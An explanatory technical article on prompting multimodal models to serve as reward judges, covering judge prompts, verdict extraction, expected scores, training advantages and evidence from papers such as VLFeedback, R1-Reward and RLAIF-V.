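# Prompting a multimodal model to act as a reward model, and how far this depends on its ability to follow instructions

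## Reward models, judges and the claim about instruction-following

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or audio, as well as text. Late in its training, it writes answers and receives a numerical reward for each, which steers what it learns. A reward model is any system that produces this reward, or a preference between answers from which the training software can compute it. Developers can train a reward model on examples of good and bad answers. They can also use a capable multimodal model without further training, by giving it the image, the question and the answer and prompting it for a score or a ranking. A model used this way is called a prompted judge. Researchers working on multimodal reward models often claim that this method depends on the judge's ability to follow instructions, but they seldom test the claim.

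### What the reward does

Lambert (2026) describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model being trained, called the policy, answers prompts from a training set, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights in response. The adjustment depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for its group. Suppose the policy writes four descriptions of one photograph and the judge gives them 85, 70, 70 and 55. The average is 70, so the update makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If the judge had given all four 85, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learnt nothing from that photograph.

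Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what people want. Training can therefore keep raising the judge's score while real quality stalls or falls, a failure called over-optimisation. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for reward models outside this loop, including filtering noisy training data, evaluating finished models, and best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest.

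Some questions, such as maths problems with known answers, need no judge because a short program can check the policy's answer. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small multimodal model, Qwen-2.5-VL 3B, with a rule that gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, rose from 61.8 to 63.1. On two tests of open conversation about images, its score fell from 82.3 to 80.3 (LLaVA-Wild) and from 48.4 to 46.4 (WildVision). These changes are small and come from one small model, but their direction makes sense because an exact-match rule doesn't measure whether a longer answer is clear, complete or useful.

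Image description is the clearest example of a task with no answer key. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a photograph of a miniature train and a question about what specifics are visible. One answer mentions four red cars, a park and some potted plants, while another mentions six cars. Many other descriptions would also be correct, so a program can't grade answers by matching them to a reference string, and a person or a model has to look at the photograph.

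A judge can do this in several ways. Pointwise judging scores one answer on its own. In the example, the four-car description gets 85, with a comment that the train is standing still, not travelling as described. Pairwise judging chooses between two answers, and here the four-car description wins because its count is right. The comparison leaves out the error about the train travelling, which both descriptions contain. Listwise judging ranks several answers.

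### Three designs, and a fourth

*R1-Reward* and *BaseReward* both sort reward models into three designs. The simplest is the prompted judge, which uses a model without changing its weights. The designer writes a prompt that has slots for the question and the answers, states what to look for, and specifies the form of the verdict. Each stated standard, such as factual accuracy or conciseness, is called a criterion, and a written list of criteria or score descriptions is called a rubric.

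The second design does away with the written verdict. A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. Engineers replace that layer with a reward head, a small output layer that turns the state at the end of the answer into a single number. The head learns from preference pairs: two answers to the same question, one of which a person (or another model) has marked as better. For each pair, training pushes down this quantity, the pairwise loss:

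−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score the model gives an answer, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying σ to the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score gives the probability that the preferred answer wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and about 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

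The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. In Lambert's account, every item has a hidden strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score, this probability simplifies to σ(r(A) − r(B)). Fitting the scores to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood then gives the loss above. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the loss. A reward head's output of 3.2 therefore means nothing without another answer's score to compare it with, whereas a prompted judge's 85 at least refers to a written scale. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues describe the reward head as computationally efficient but criticize it for giving no reasons.

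In the remaining design, the model first writes a critique of the answer, and a reward head then produces the score with that critique as input. Reading the critique helps people see where the score came from. But a bad critique makes the score worse, as Zhang and colleagues warn in *BaseReward*, and the model needs training data in a suitable format.

This sorting leaves out the trained judge, a design that matters a great deal for the dispute. It writes its verdict as text, as a prompted judge does, but has been trained on judging data. The model R1-Reward is an example. In its experiments, *BaseReward* includes such models under generative reward models. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division into discriminative models, which compute a number, and generative models, which write text. The basic training loss for a generative model is the negative log-probability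 it assigns to the correct label, such as "A" when people preferred answer A. A prompted judge and a trained judge can therefore share an architecture, and even a prompt, and differ only in their weights.

### How prompting came to supply rewards

Using a model to give feedback predates multimodal judges. *Constitutional AI* (2022) presents a method for training a text assistant to be helpful and harmless. In earlier work, crowdworkers had compared answers for both qualities. The new method kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model, called the feedback model, for the harmlessness comparisons, which were posed as multiple-choice questions. The feedback model's choices were added to the training data of a separate preference model, which supplied the reward during the assistant's training. Prompted models are still used to label data in this way, and they are also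 used to score answers directly. People describe both as using a model for feedback.

The judge prompt that later work most often builds on comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants. Lambert, who reproduces the prompt, calls the paper behind it one of the seminal works in the area. The judge is given a user question and two answers, and has to pick the better answer based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must compare the answers and explain itself briefly before giving a verdict, and must not be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. The verdict has to be one of three letters in double square brackets, the third being for a tie. Most of these instructions concern what to weigh, what to disregard and how to report the verdict, and a model can fail to follow any of them. Very little in the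 prompt helps a judge work out which answer is correct. Lambert writes that after judges of this kind proved useful for evaluation, many developers began to use them in place of reward models to create and use preference data.

The first strong judge models could not process images, so to judge answers about images, some benchmarks used the text-only version of GPT-4 and added text to the prompt in place of the picture. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which accepts images, removed the need for this. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues listed a range of benchmarks in which a multimodal model judged visual chat or detailed captions, some pointwise and some pairwise. GPT-4V's ratings were also used as training data. In VLFeedback, a dataset of answers from 12 multimodal models, GPT-4V rated each answer on three dimensions.

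Xiong and colleagues built LLaVA-Critic as an open model that could replace the commercial judges. They gathered evaluation prompts from seven benchmarks, had GPT-4o score answers under those prompts and explain the scores, and added pairs with known preferences. They then trained an existing open model on the resulting 113,000 samples to produce both verdicts and justifications, so LLaVA-Critic learnt much of its judging from a prompted GPT-4o.

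### The claim and its origin

In the related-work section of *R1-Reward* (May 2025), Zhang and colleagues describe prompting a model for a score or ranking, but object that "this method heavily depends on the model's instruction-following ability and comprehension." *BaseReward* (September 2025) repeats the sentence in its related-work section. The repetition adds little weight to the claim, because Yi-Fan Zhang is the first author of both papers.

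Neither paper tests the claim. *BaseReward* includes an untrained prompted judge in one comparison, but that comparison does not separate instruction-following from other things that training might change. Both papers cite LLaVA-Critic as their example of the prompted method, which is odd because it was trained as a judge. The LLaVA-Critic paper comes closest to the claim when it discusses the choice of a starting model. Xiong and colleagues call it crucial that this model can already follow diverse instructions well, because it is then equipped for a wide range of visual tasks. If they are right, a trained judge also depends on its starting model's ability to follow instructions.

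The claim is plausible and may still be true, but plausible claims in related-work sections often go unchecked. This one also combines two abilities. A model can have one without the other, and the evidence on each is different.

For a judge, instruction-following means doing what the judging prompt specifies: giving the verdict in the required form, applying the stated criteria and ignoring anything the prompt excludes. Comprehension means understanding the image, the question and the answers well enough to identify the right answer. In the miniature train example, a judge that counts six cars where there are four has a comprehension problem, and it may follow every line of its prompt and still choose the wrong description. A judge that counts correctly can still fail at instruction-following. It may choose the six-car description because it is longer, although the prompt excludes length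 as a criterion, or it may choose the right description but report it in a form that the training software cannot read.

Zhang and colleagues write in *R1-Reward* that their training forces the model to learn the format of the task and so avoids the shortcomings of prompting. They seem to be thinking partly of verdicts that can't be read. That would be a narrow problem, and perhaps an easy one to fix. A judge that formats its verdicts correctly but applies the wrong criteria is a more serious problem, because its rewards look normal.

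Poor comprehension is a problem for trained reward models as well as prompted judges. A reward head also sits on top of a multimodal model, and if that model cannot make out the cars in the photograph, the head's score will be unreliable. Comprehension therefore affects the choice between prompting and training only if training on preference pairs improves it. Poor instruction-following is a problem more specific to prompted judges, since a plain reward head has no verdict format to get wrong and takes its standards from the preference data.

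### How researchers measure a judge

Judges are usually evaluated by judge accuracy, the share of answer pairs on which the judge prefers the answer that humans or a checker marked as better. Three collections of such pairs recur in this literature. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,000 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and covers correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. VL-RewardBench covers general questions, hallucination (claims about things not in the image) and reasoning. MM-RLHF-Reward Bench reports ordinary accuracy and a stricter figure, Acc+, which counts a sample as correct only if the judge gets all of its pairs right.

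Chance accuracy on pairs is 50%, so an accuracy of 65% is only 15 points better than guessing. Chance on Acc+ is lower wherever a sample has more than one pair. VL-RewardBench gives both an overall accuracy, calculated over all pairs, and a macro average, which weights its categories equally. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, *R1-Reward* reports 65.8% overall and a macro average of 62.4%, while *MSRL* lists the macro average. Comparing the overall figure from one paper with the macro average from the other would give a 3.4-point gap where none exists.

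Several models in the *R1-Reward* results score well below chance. On VL-RewardBench, the open models VITA-1.5 and SliME reach 16.5% and 19.0% overall. Ignorance alone cannot explain this, because a judge that guessed would get about half the pairs right. Either these models systematically favour the answer that people rejected, or they often fail to give a verdict the scorers accept and the scorers count those failures as errors. The first could come from poor comprehension or from ignoring the criteria, and the second looks like a failure to follow instructions, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which occurred.

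## How a prompt and its answer become a reward

A prompted judge writes text, but training requires a numerical reward. The training software first assembles a prompt from the image, the question, the answers, the criteria and the required output format, and the judge generates a verdict. The software then finds the verdict in the judge's output, converts it to a number, and uses the number to select answers or train a model. Choices at each step can change the reward even when the judge and the answer stay the same.

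### Writing the prompt

Suppose the image is a bar chart of a city's annual rainfall from 2019 to 2024, and the question asks in which year rainfall dropped most and by how much. A short pointwise prompt could read:

> The image is a chart. Below are a question about it and one answer.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer: {answer}
>
> Rate the answer from 1 (useless) to 5 (correct and complete). Check every value in the answer against the chart. If the main conclusion is wrong, give 1 or 2. Ignore length and tone.
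>
> Reply with one digit from 1 to 5 and nothing else.

The software fills the slots in braces and attaches the chart. The rest of the prompt is the same for every answer. The wording leaves open whether an answer with the right year and a slightly wrong amount deserves a 3 or a 4, so two judges could both follow it exactly and still disagree. A designer can close such gaps by describing each score or by giving the judge a reference answer to check against. *Uniworld-V2* (2025) describes training image-editing models on the scores of an untrained multimodal judge. The judge's prompt has one part that covers all edits and another for the particular type of edit, such as replacing an object or changing a background.

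The designer also decides whether the judge should reason before it gives a verdict. *MSRL* (Wang and colleagues) has the judge put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final preference inside another, so that software can extract the preference. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the judge to solve the question itself before comparing the answers, because text models often misjudge answers to questions that they can solve. Reasoning takes extra computation and changes the probabilities behind the verdict, which affects the expected scores described below.

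### Judging one answer, two, or all of them

With a pointwise prompt, the judge sees each answer separately, so N answers take N calls.

Because the order of the answers can affect a pairwise judge's verdict, designers commonly run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. They then have to combine two verdicts that may conflict. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but 40% when A comes second. Counting each run as one vote produces a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A 65% and makes it the winner.

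*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods on text answers. Averaging before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 56.7% to 73.1% when the judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with three possible verdicts. A tie earned half credit. The whole gain came from pairs on which the two runs disagreed, since the methods give the same result when the runs agree.

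The software can turn comparisons into one reward per answer by computing each answer's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. This normally means comparing every pair. A sorting algorithm would need fewer comparisons, but it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and judges' preferences don't always follow that rule.

Listwise judging takes a single call, in which the judge can rank the answers directly or write out the pairwise preferences first. Swapping the order is no longer a practical safeguard, because eight answers can appear in 40,320 orders. Listwise judging also becomes harder when the answers are images. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that multimodal models get sharply worse once a prompt contains more than about five to ten images.

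| Method | Calls for N answers | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | N | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pairwise, every pair, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Pairwise, every pair, both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 56 | 240 |
| Pairwise against one chosen answer, both orders | 2(N − 1) | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A training run with 10,000 questions and eight answers to each would take 80,000 pointwise calls, or 560,000 pairwise calls if every pair is judged in both orders. Comparing only one chosen answer with the other seven reduces this to 140,000, but the rewards then depend heavily on which answer the designer chose.

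### Finding the verdict

The simplest way to extract a verdict is to search the judge's reply for a pattern, such as a digit after the word "Rating". This works as long as the judge keeps to the format. If it replies "4 out of 5", software that takes the last digit will record a 5 without reporting an error. A reply may also contain no usable score, because the judge refused or reached its length limit before finishing its explanation.

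Wang, Zhang and Choi describe their extraction rules in unusual detail. Where the prompt specifies a format, they look for the score at the specified place. Otherwise they use the last position in the output where the judge put more than half of its probability on valid verdicts. If no such position exists, they record the lowest score, 1, or a tie when the judge was comparing answers. They found that their smaller judges often left out the braces that the format required, so they made the instruction easier for those models by removing the braces from the prompt.

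### Whole scores and expected scores

A language model computes probabilities for its next token, a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At the position of the score, a judge might give "4" a probability of 50%, "5" 45% and "3" 5%. Ordinary extraction keeps only the most likely score, 4. The expected score uses all the probabilities:

expected score = Σ k × P(k)

The sum runs over the permitted scores k, and P(k) is the probability of each score, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. Here the result is 5 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.05 = 4.4. *Uniworld-V2* uses this method with scores from 0 to 5, then divides by 5 to get a reward between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no verdict, the equivalent is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes or no as a one-bit version of this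 number.

The main benefit of using the expected value is fewer ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small open models on two collections of text answers. The expected value was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, using the expected value raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those tied pairs, the expected scores picked the right answer 72% and 69% of the time, so the probabilities held information about which answer was better that was lost when only the most likely score was kept.

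A finer scale doesn't fix this by itself. When the researchers extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of small text judges and datasets. Expected scores agreed better with human scores in most of the valid runs, but each scale was best for some combination, so a designer can't simply copy the best scale from another experiment.

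Reasoning before the verdict can remove much of the benefit, because once the judge has written an explanation, it tends to put nearly all its probability on the score that matches that explanation. In the experiments of Wang, Zhang and Choi, the expected scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. The smaller models did need to write an explanation when choosing the better of two answers. None of these judges was given images, and a judge that must read several values off a chart may gain more from reasoning than it loses in the detail of its scores.

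Some multimodal judges put nearly all the probability on one score for most answers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three judges put more than 99% of the probability on a single score from 1 to 5. LLaVA-Critic-7B did so for 25.6% of answers, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B for 43.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 83.0%. Above 99%, the expected score can differ from the most likely score by at most 0.04, so the two are practically the same for most of Gemini's verdicts. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes using a very high temperature to flatten the probabilities for text summaries before computing the expected score. This spreads the scores out, but how much depends on the temperature the designer picks.

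Expected scores also require access to the probabilities. Some commercial services withhold them, and the one that *Auditing the Judge* examines returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a five-point scale but not for all the scores from 1 to 100. Some models also split a number such as 87 into two tokens, so no single position holds the whole score. Without probabilities, the software can sample several verdicts and average them. For the judge above, one sampled score has a standard deviation of about 0.58 around the true expected score of 4.4. Averaging 16 samples reduces that to about 0.15, at up to 16 times the cost. Lambert mentions a cheaper practice, setting the temperature to 0, which makes ratings more stable by always taking the most likely token but does not remove the ties.

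### Three uses for the number

Best-of-N makes the lightest demands on the judge, because only the top of the ranking matters.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of answers. For each question, the software takes a high-scoring answer as preferred and a low-scoring one as rejected, and training then minimises:

−log σ( β [ log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

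Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. This is the pairwise loss for a reward head, with the score r replaced by β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become during training. The judge can label all the pairs before training starts. However, the loss doesn't depend on how far apart the judge's scores are, so a pair scored 4.4 and 2.1 counts as much as one scored 4.4 and 4.3, unless the designer filters out close pairs.

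In group-relative reinforcement learning, the judge scores fresh answers throughout training, and the software turns each group's scores into advantages. Common implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Converting a 1–5 scale to 0–1 makes no difference here because of the division, but the scale matters if the designer adds the judge's score to another reward, such as one for correct formatting.

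### Four answers to a chart question

Suppose the policy gives four answers to the rainfall question. Answer A has the right year and the right amount, and shows both bar values. B is also correct but shows no values. C has the right year and misreads the amount, and D has the wrong year. The judge assigns these probabilities:

| Answer | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Expected score | Most likely score |
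|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4.4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 |

The expected scores have a mean of 3.5. The squared differences from it average 0.735, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.86. A's advantage is therefore (4.4 − 3.5) / 0.86, or about 1.05. The table below gives the advantages for all four answers under three kinds of reward. The win rates assume that a pairwise judge ranks the answers in the same order, so A wins all three of its comparisons, B two, C one and D none.

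| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score (4.4, 3.9, 3.6, 2.1) | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.12 | −1.63 |
| Most likely score (4, 4, 4, 2) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Win rate (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

With whole scores, the policy learns to avoid the wrong year but is rewarded as much for C's misread amount as for A's correct one. Expected scores separate the two. Win rates separate them further and make C's advantage negative, because a ranking spaces the answers evenly even though C was much closer to B than to D. A listwise ranking with evenly spaced rewards gives the same advantages as win rates.

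Whole scores have the same weakness in the other uses. Best-of-N would have to choose among A, B and C at random. For DPO, the software could reject D but would have no basis for choosing the preferred answer.

Expected scores cause a different problem when all the answers are about equally good. Four answers with expected scores of 4.80, 4.79, 4.79 and 4.78 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The first answer's lead of 0.01 over the average may be pure noise, yet it produces a larger advantage than A's lead of 0.9 did in the chart example. Whole-number scores would all be 5 and produce no update. *Uniworld-V2* addresses this by discarding groups with a high average and a small spread. *RubricRM* (2026), on judges for generated and edited images, reports that training eventually became unstable without a filter for low-spread groups and stayed steady with one. Another option is to leave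 out the division by the spread. Lambert describes a method that only subtracts the average of the other answers' rewards, which would give the leading answer an advantage of 0.013.

### When the software cannot read the verdict

If the judge's reply about A contains no readable score and the software records a 0, the whole-number scores become 0, 4, 4 and 2, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66.

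| Treatment of A's verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, score 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Unreadable, recorded as 0 | −1.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Unreadable, recorded as 1 | −1.35 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.58 |
| Unreadable, dropped | none | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

The best answer now gets the strongest penalty. The 0 also affects the rest of the group by lowering the average and widening the spread, so D, which has the wrong year, gets a push of only −0.30 instead of −1.73. Recording the lowest valid score, 1, instead of 0 hardly helps. In best-of-N, the same failure would do much less harm, since the user would get B or C. In DPO, A could become the rejected answer in a pair, and training would then treat a wrong label as a real preference.

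Such failures mostly add noise if they occur at random, but they do lasting harm if they depend on the answer. For example, long answers might lead the judge to write long explanations that get cut off before the verdict. The policy would then learn to write short answers, even though the prompt tells the judge to ignore length and the judge may well have done so. Average reward would rise, so a developer who looked only at that would miss the problem.

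When the software can't read a verdict, it can ask the model again. At temperature 0 the same prompt will usually produce the same unreadable reply, so a retry needs a higher temperature or a reminder about the format. Retries add little overhead if failures are rare, but they need a limit, and the software still needs a rule for when every retry fails.

Constrained output prevents the failure altogether. The software either allows the judge to generate only a permitted score, or writes the start of the reply itself and reads the next token. Wang, Zhang and Choi used the second method to get scores without explanations from their small models, starting the reply with text such as "Rating A:". But the constraint can hide a judge's failure to judge. Suppose a judge puts 97% of its probability on starting a sentence such as "I cannot read this chart" and 3% on the five digits. Rescaling the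 digits' probabilities to sum to 100% then produces an ordinary-looking score. Software that computes expected scores should therefore check the total probability on valid scores before rescaling. The 50% threshold that Wang, Zhang and Choi use to locate a verdict could serve as this check.

Dropping the sample is the safest remedy for the group in the example, because A gets no update and the other three keep sensible advantages. But it discards data, which introduces a bias if the judge fails mostly on difficult images, because the policy then gets less training on them. Developers who train a judge can also teach it the format directly. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues reward the judge during its training with 1 point for the right output structure and 1 for the right preference.

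All these remedies are ordinary engineering, and a developer can count unreadable verdicts before training starts, so format errors are a weak reason to reject prompted judges. But the remedies don't help when a judge misapplies its criteria.

### Optimising the prompt

When a judge misapplies its criteria, one response is to rewrite them. In February 2026, Pan and colleagues published a method that does this automatically for judges of images, without changing the judge's weights. It runs the judge on images that people have labelled, collects the judge's mistakes and gives them to a second model, OpenAI's o3, which proposes a better judge prompt.

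This approach already existed for text. With images, it runs into the limit on how many pictures a model can handle at once, so o3 can't learn from many mistakes in one go. Pan and colleagues therefore replace each image with a written description when they show the mistakes to o3, though the judge itself still sees the original. A generic description may omit the very detail that caused the mistake, such as a distorted hand, so the method also optimises the prompt that produces the descriptions. That makes two nested loops:

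1. In the inner loop, o3 proposes several description prompts. For each one, the software describes the mistakes, obtains a revised judge prompt and measures how much the judge's errors fall. It keeps the description prompt that led to the largest fall.
2. In the outer loop, o3 uses those descriptions to revise the judge prompt. The process then starts again with new mistakes, for up to five rounds.

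The experiments covered four tasks: deciding whether an image is safe (UnsafeBench), deciding whether it matches a text (SeeTRUE), rating how well it matches a text (ImageReward) and rating how natural it looks (AGIN). The figures are the share of test images for which the judge's label exactly matched the human label, before and after optimisation.

| Judge | UnsafeBench | SeeTRUE | ImageReward | AGIN |
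|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67% → 82% | 75% → 82% | 25% → 34% | 8% → 14% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 65% → 84% | 75% → 77% | 29% → 36% | 21% → 28% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 69% → 90% | 76% → 80% | 22% → 35% | 30% → 38% |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, but by widely varying amounts. The safety task improved by 15 to 21 points. Its starting prompt called for a verdict of safe or unsafe without defining either, so the judge had no indication of where the human labellers drew the line. On AGIN, Qwen's final accuracy was 14%, the same as random guessing on the seven-point scale. Exact matching is a strict test for ratings, since a 5 counts as wrong when the human gave a 6, but the better prompt clearly didn't make Qwen a good judge of naturalness.

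The new method's advantage over other ways of optimising prompts is less certain. The methods were compared on UnsafeBench by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The new method led the next best by 17 points with Maverick as the judge, but by only 2 points with each of the other judges. The test set had 110 images, too few for a 2-point lead to be strong evidence. The optimised descriptions did help in a separate comparison using Llama-4-Scout, where F1 on the safety task rose from 0.73 with a fixed description prompt to 0.81 with the full method.

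The rewritten prompts are much more specific. Under the original SeeTRUE prompt, the judge answered 1 or 0 depending on whether the image was aligned with the text. The optimised version for Maverick lists what to check, including counts, colours, actions and positions, and the judge must answer 0 if any checkable statement is wrong or can't be confirmed. The new AGIN prompt describes each of the seven scores, and the judge must choose the lower score when in doubt.

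Since the weights never changed, the gains must come from the judge acting on better instructions. Vague prompts therefore caused some of what looked like poor judgement, and these three models could follow long, detailed criteria well enough to benefit. But the better prompts came from human labels, between 100 and 200 examples for each task. An optimised prompt stores some of the information from those labels as text, while a trained judge would store it in its weights. Comparing the two is fair only if both used the same labels. A gap between a trained judge and a one-line prompt may mostly show how little effort went into the prompt.

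## The case for prompting a capable model without judge training

The simplest argument for a prompted judge is that it needs no training. Zhang and colleagues trained BaseReward on 2.8 million preference pairs, using 64 H100 processors. A developer who prompts an existing model instead needs only some human labels to check its judgments.

A prompted judge is also easier to update when standards change. If a developer decides that answers should be shorter, they can edit one sentence of the judge's prompt, whereas a reward model trained on last year's preference data will still favor the old length. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a multimodal model from ByteDance, describes how the team kept revising both its annotation guidelines and its training data to keep its reward model up to date.

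A prompted judge, like a trained one, can also give reasons for its verdicts. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict, but they help people find mistakes.

The most far-reaching argument is that the judge improves whenever the underlying model does. *PromptEcho* (2026), which uses Qwen3-VL-32B to provide rewards for training image generators, argues that when a stronger open model appears, developers can swap it in without collecting new annotations or retraining a reward model. The new model may respond differently to the old prompt, so developers need to check the judge again, but this takes much less work than building a new dataset.

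### GPT-4V as an annotator

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of these ideas on images. It is now mainly of historical interest because its judge, GPT-4V, is several generations old. Li, Xie and colleagues collected 82,400 instructions about images and had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness (relevance to the user's question), visual faithfulness (consistency with the image) and ethical considerations (offensive, biased or harmful content), and wrote a rationale for its scores.

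To save money, the researchers put four answers and all three criteria into a single call. This cost about 0.4 cents per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset. They estimate that this is 1/45 of the cost of human annotation, though their own comparison lists one human-labelled dataset at 50 cents per sample, which would make it 1/125.

To check GPT-4V's labels, the researchers asked volunteers to compare 200 pairs of answers under the same guidelines. GPT-4V agreed with the volunteers on 76% of pairs, as often as the volunteers agreed with each other. On 200 pairs from a safety subset, GPT-4V agreed with the volunteers 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69% of the time. With samples this small, each figure could be off by about six percentage points. GPT-4V was therefore about as good a labeller as another volunteer, which is a modest standard when volunteers disagree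 on about a quarter of the pairs. When it made mistakes, it had sometimes misread the image and sometimes written conflicting rationales.

The ratings for helpfulness and visual faithfulness also had very similar distributions. Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness score. If so, GPT-4V was not applying the criteria separately, even though its prompt required it to.

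The researchers then trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a small open model, on the labels with DPO. They ranked the answers by the average of the three ratings and discarded ties. The resulting model, Silkie, improved on all six measures reported. The researchers also tried cheaper ways of using the same answers as controls, and the results of these controls are more informative than Silkie's gains.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MM-Vet |
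|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer preferred | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's own answer preferred | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| Imitating GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

MME perception tests whether a model recognises what is in an image, and MM-Vet tests several abilities together. Training the model to prefer longer answers, or to prefer GPT-4V's own answers, lowered its perception score, so GPT-4V's ratings must have reflected more than either preference. Training the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers gave slightly better results than Silkie on these two tests, but made it worse at mathematical and expert-level questions. Silkie improved on both kinds of question, from 40.0 to 42.5 on MathVista and from 35.9 to 37.4 on MMMU.

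Human labels still worked better against hallucination, the problem they targeted. The researchers compared 1,400 of these human-labelled pairs with 1,400 of their own, labelled by GPT-4V. The human labels reduced hallucination but lowered the model's scores on MM-Vet and reasoning, while GPT-4V's labels improved perception and MM-Vet scores and left hallucination roughly unchanged. The model barely improved when trained on less than a fifth of the dataset, so GPT-4V's labels were useful partly because the team could afford so many.

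### Checking one claim at a time

An open model given the same kind of job does much worse, and defenders of prompting have mostly responded by making the job easier. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had an open model check an answer's claims individually instead of rating the whole answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
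2. The software turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and the judge answers it while looking at the image.
3. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes".

Both descriptions of the miniature train wrongly describe it as moving. A judge that interprets the photograph correctly would give the four-car description −1 and the six-car description −2, because the latter also gets the number of cars wrong. These scores rank the descriptions correctly and still reflect the error they share.

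To measure the effect, the researchers compared these labels with labels from a long prompt that listed several criteria and asked for one overall score. They then trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on each set of labels and measured what share of its image descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image. Before this training, 54.5% did.

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Descriptions with invented objects after training |
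|---|---|---|
| Open judge, overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Open judge, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller open judge (12B), claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Agreement here means people found the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as agreement. That is why VLFeedback gets 92.3% here and 76% in its own study. The comparison with GPT-4V is also inexact, because VLFeedback pairs answers from different models, while Yu and colleagues sampled both answers from the same model to keep differences of style out of the data.

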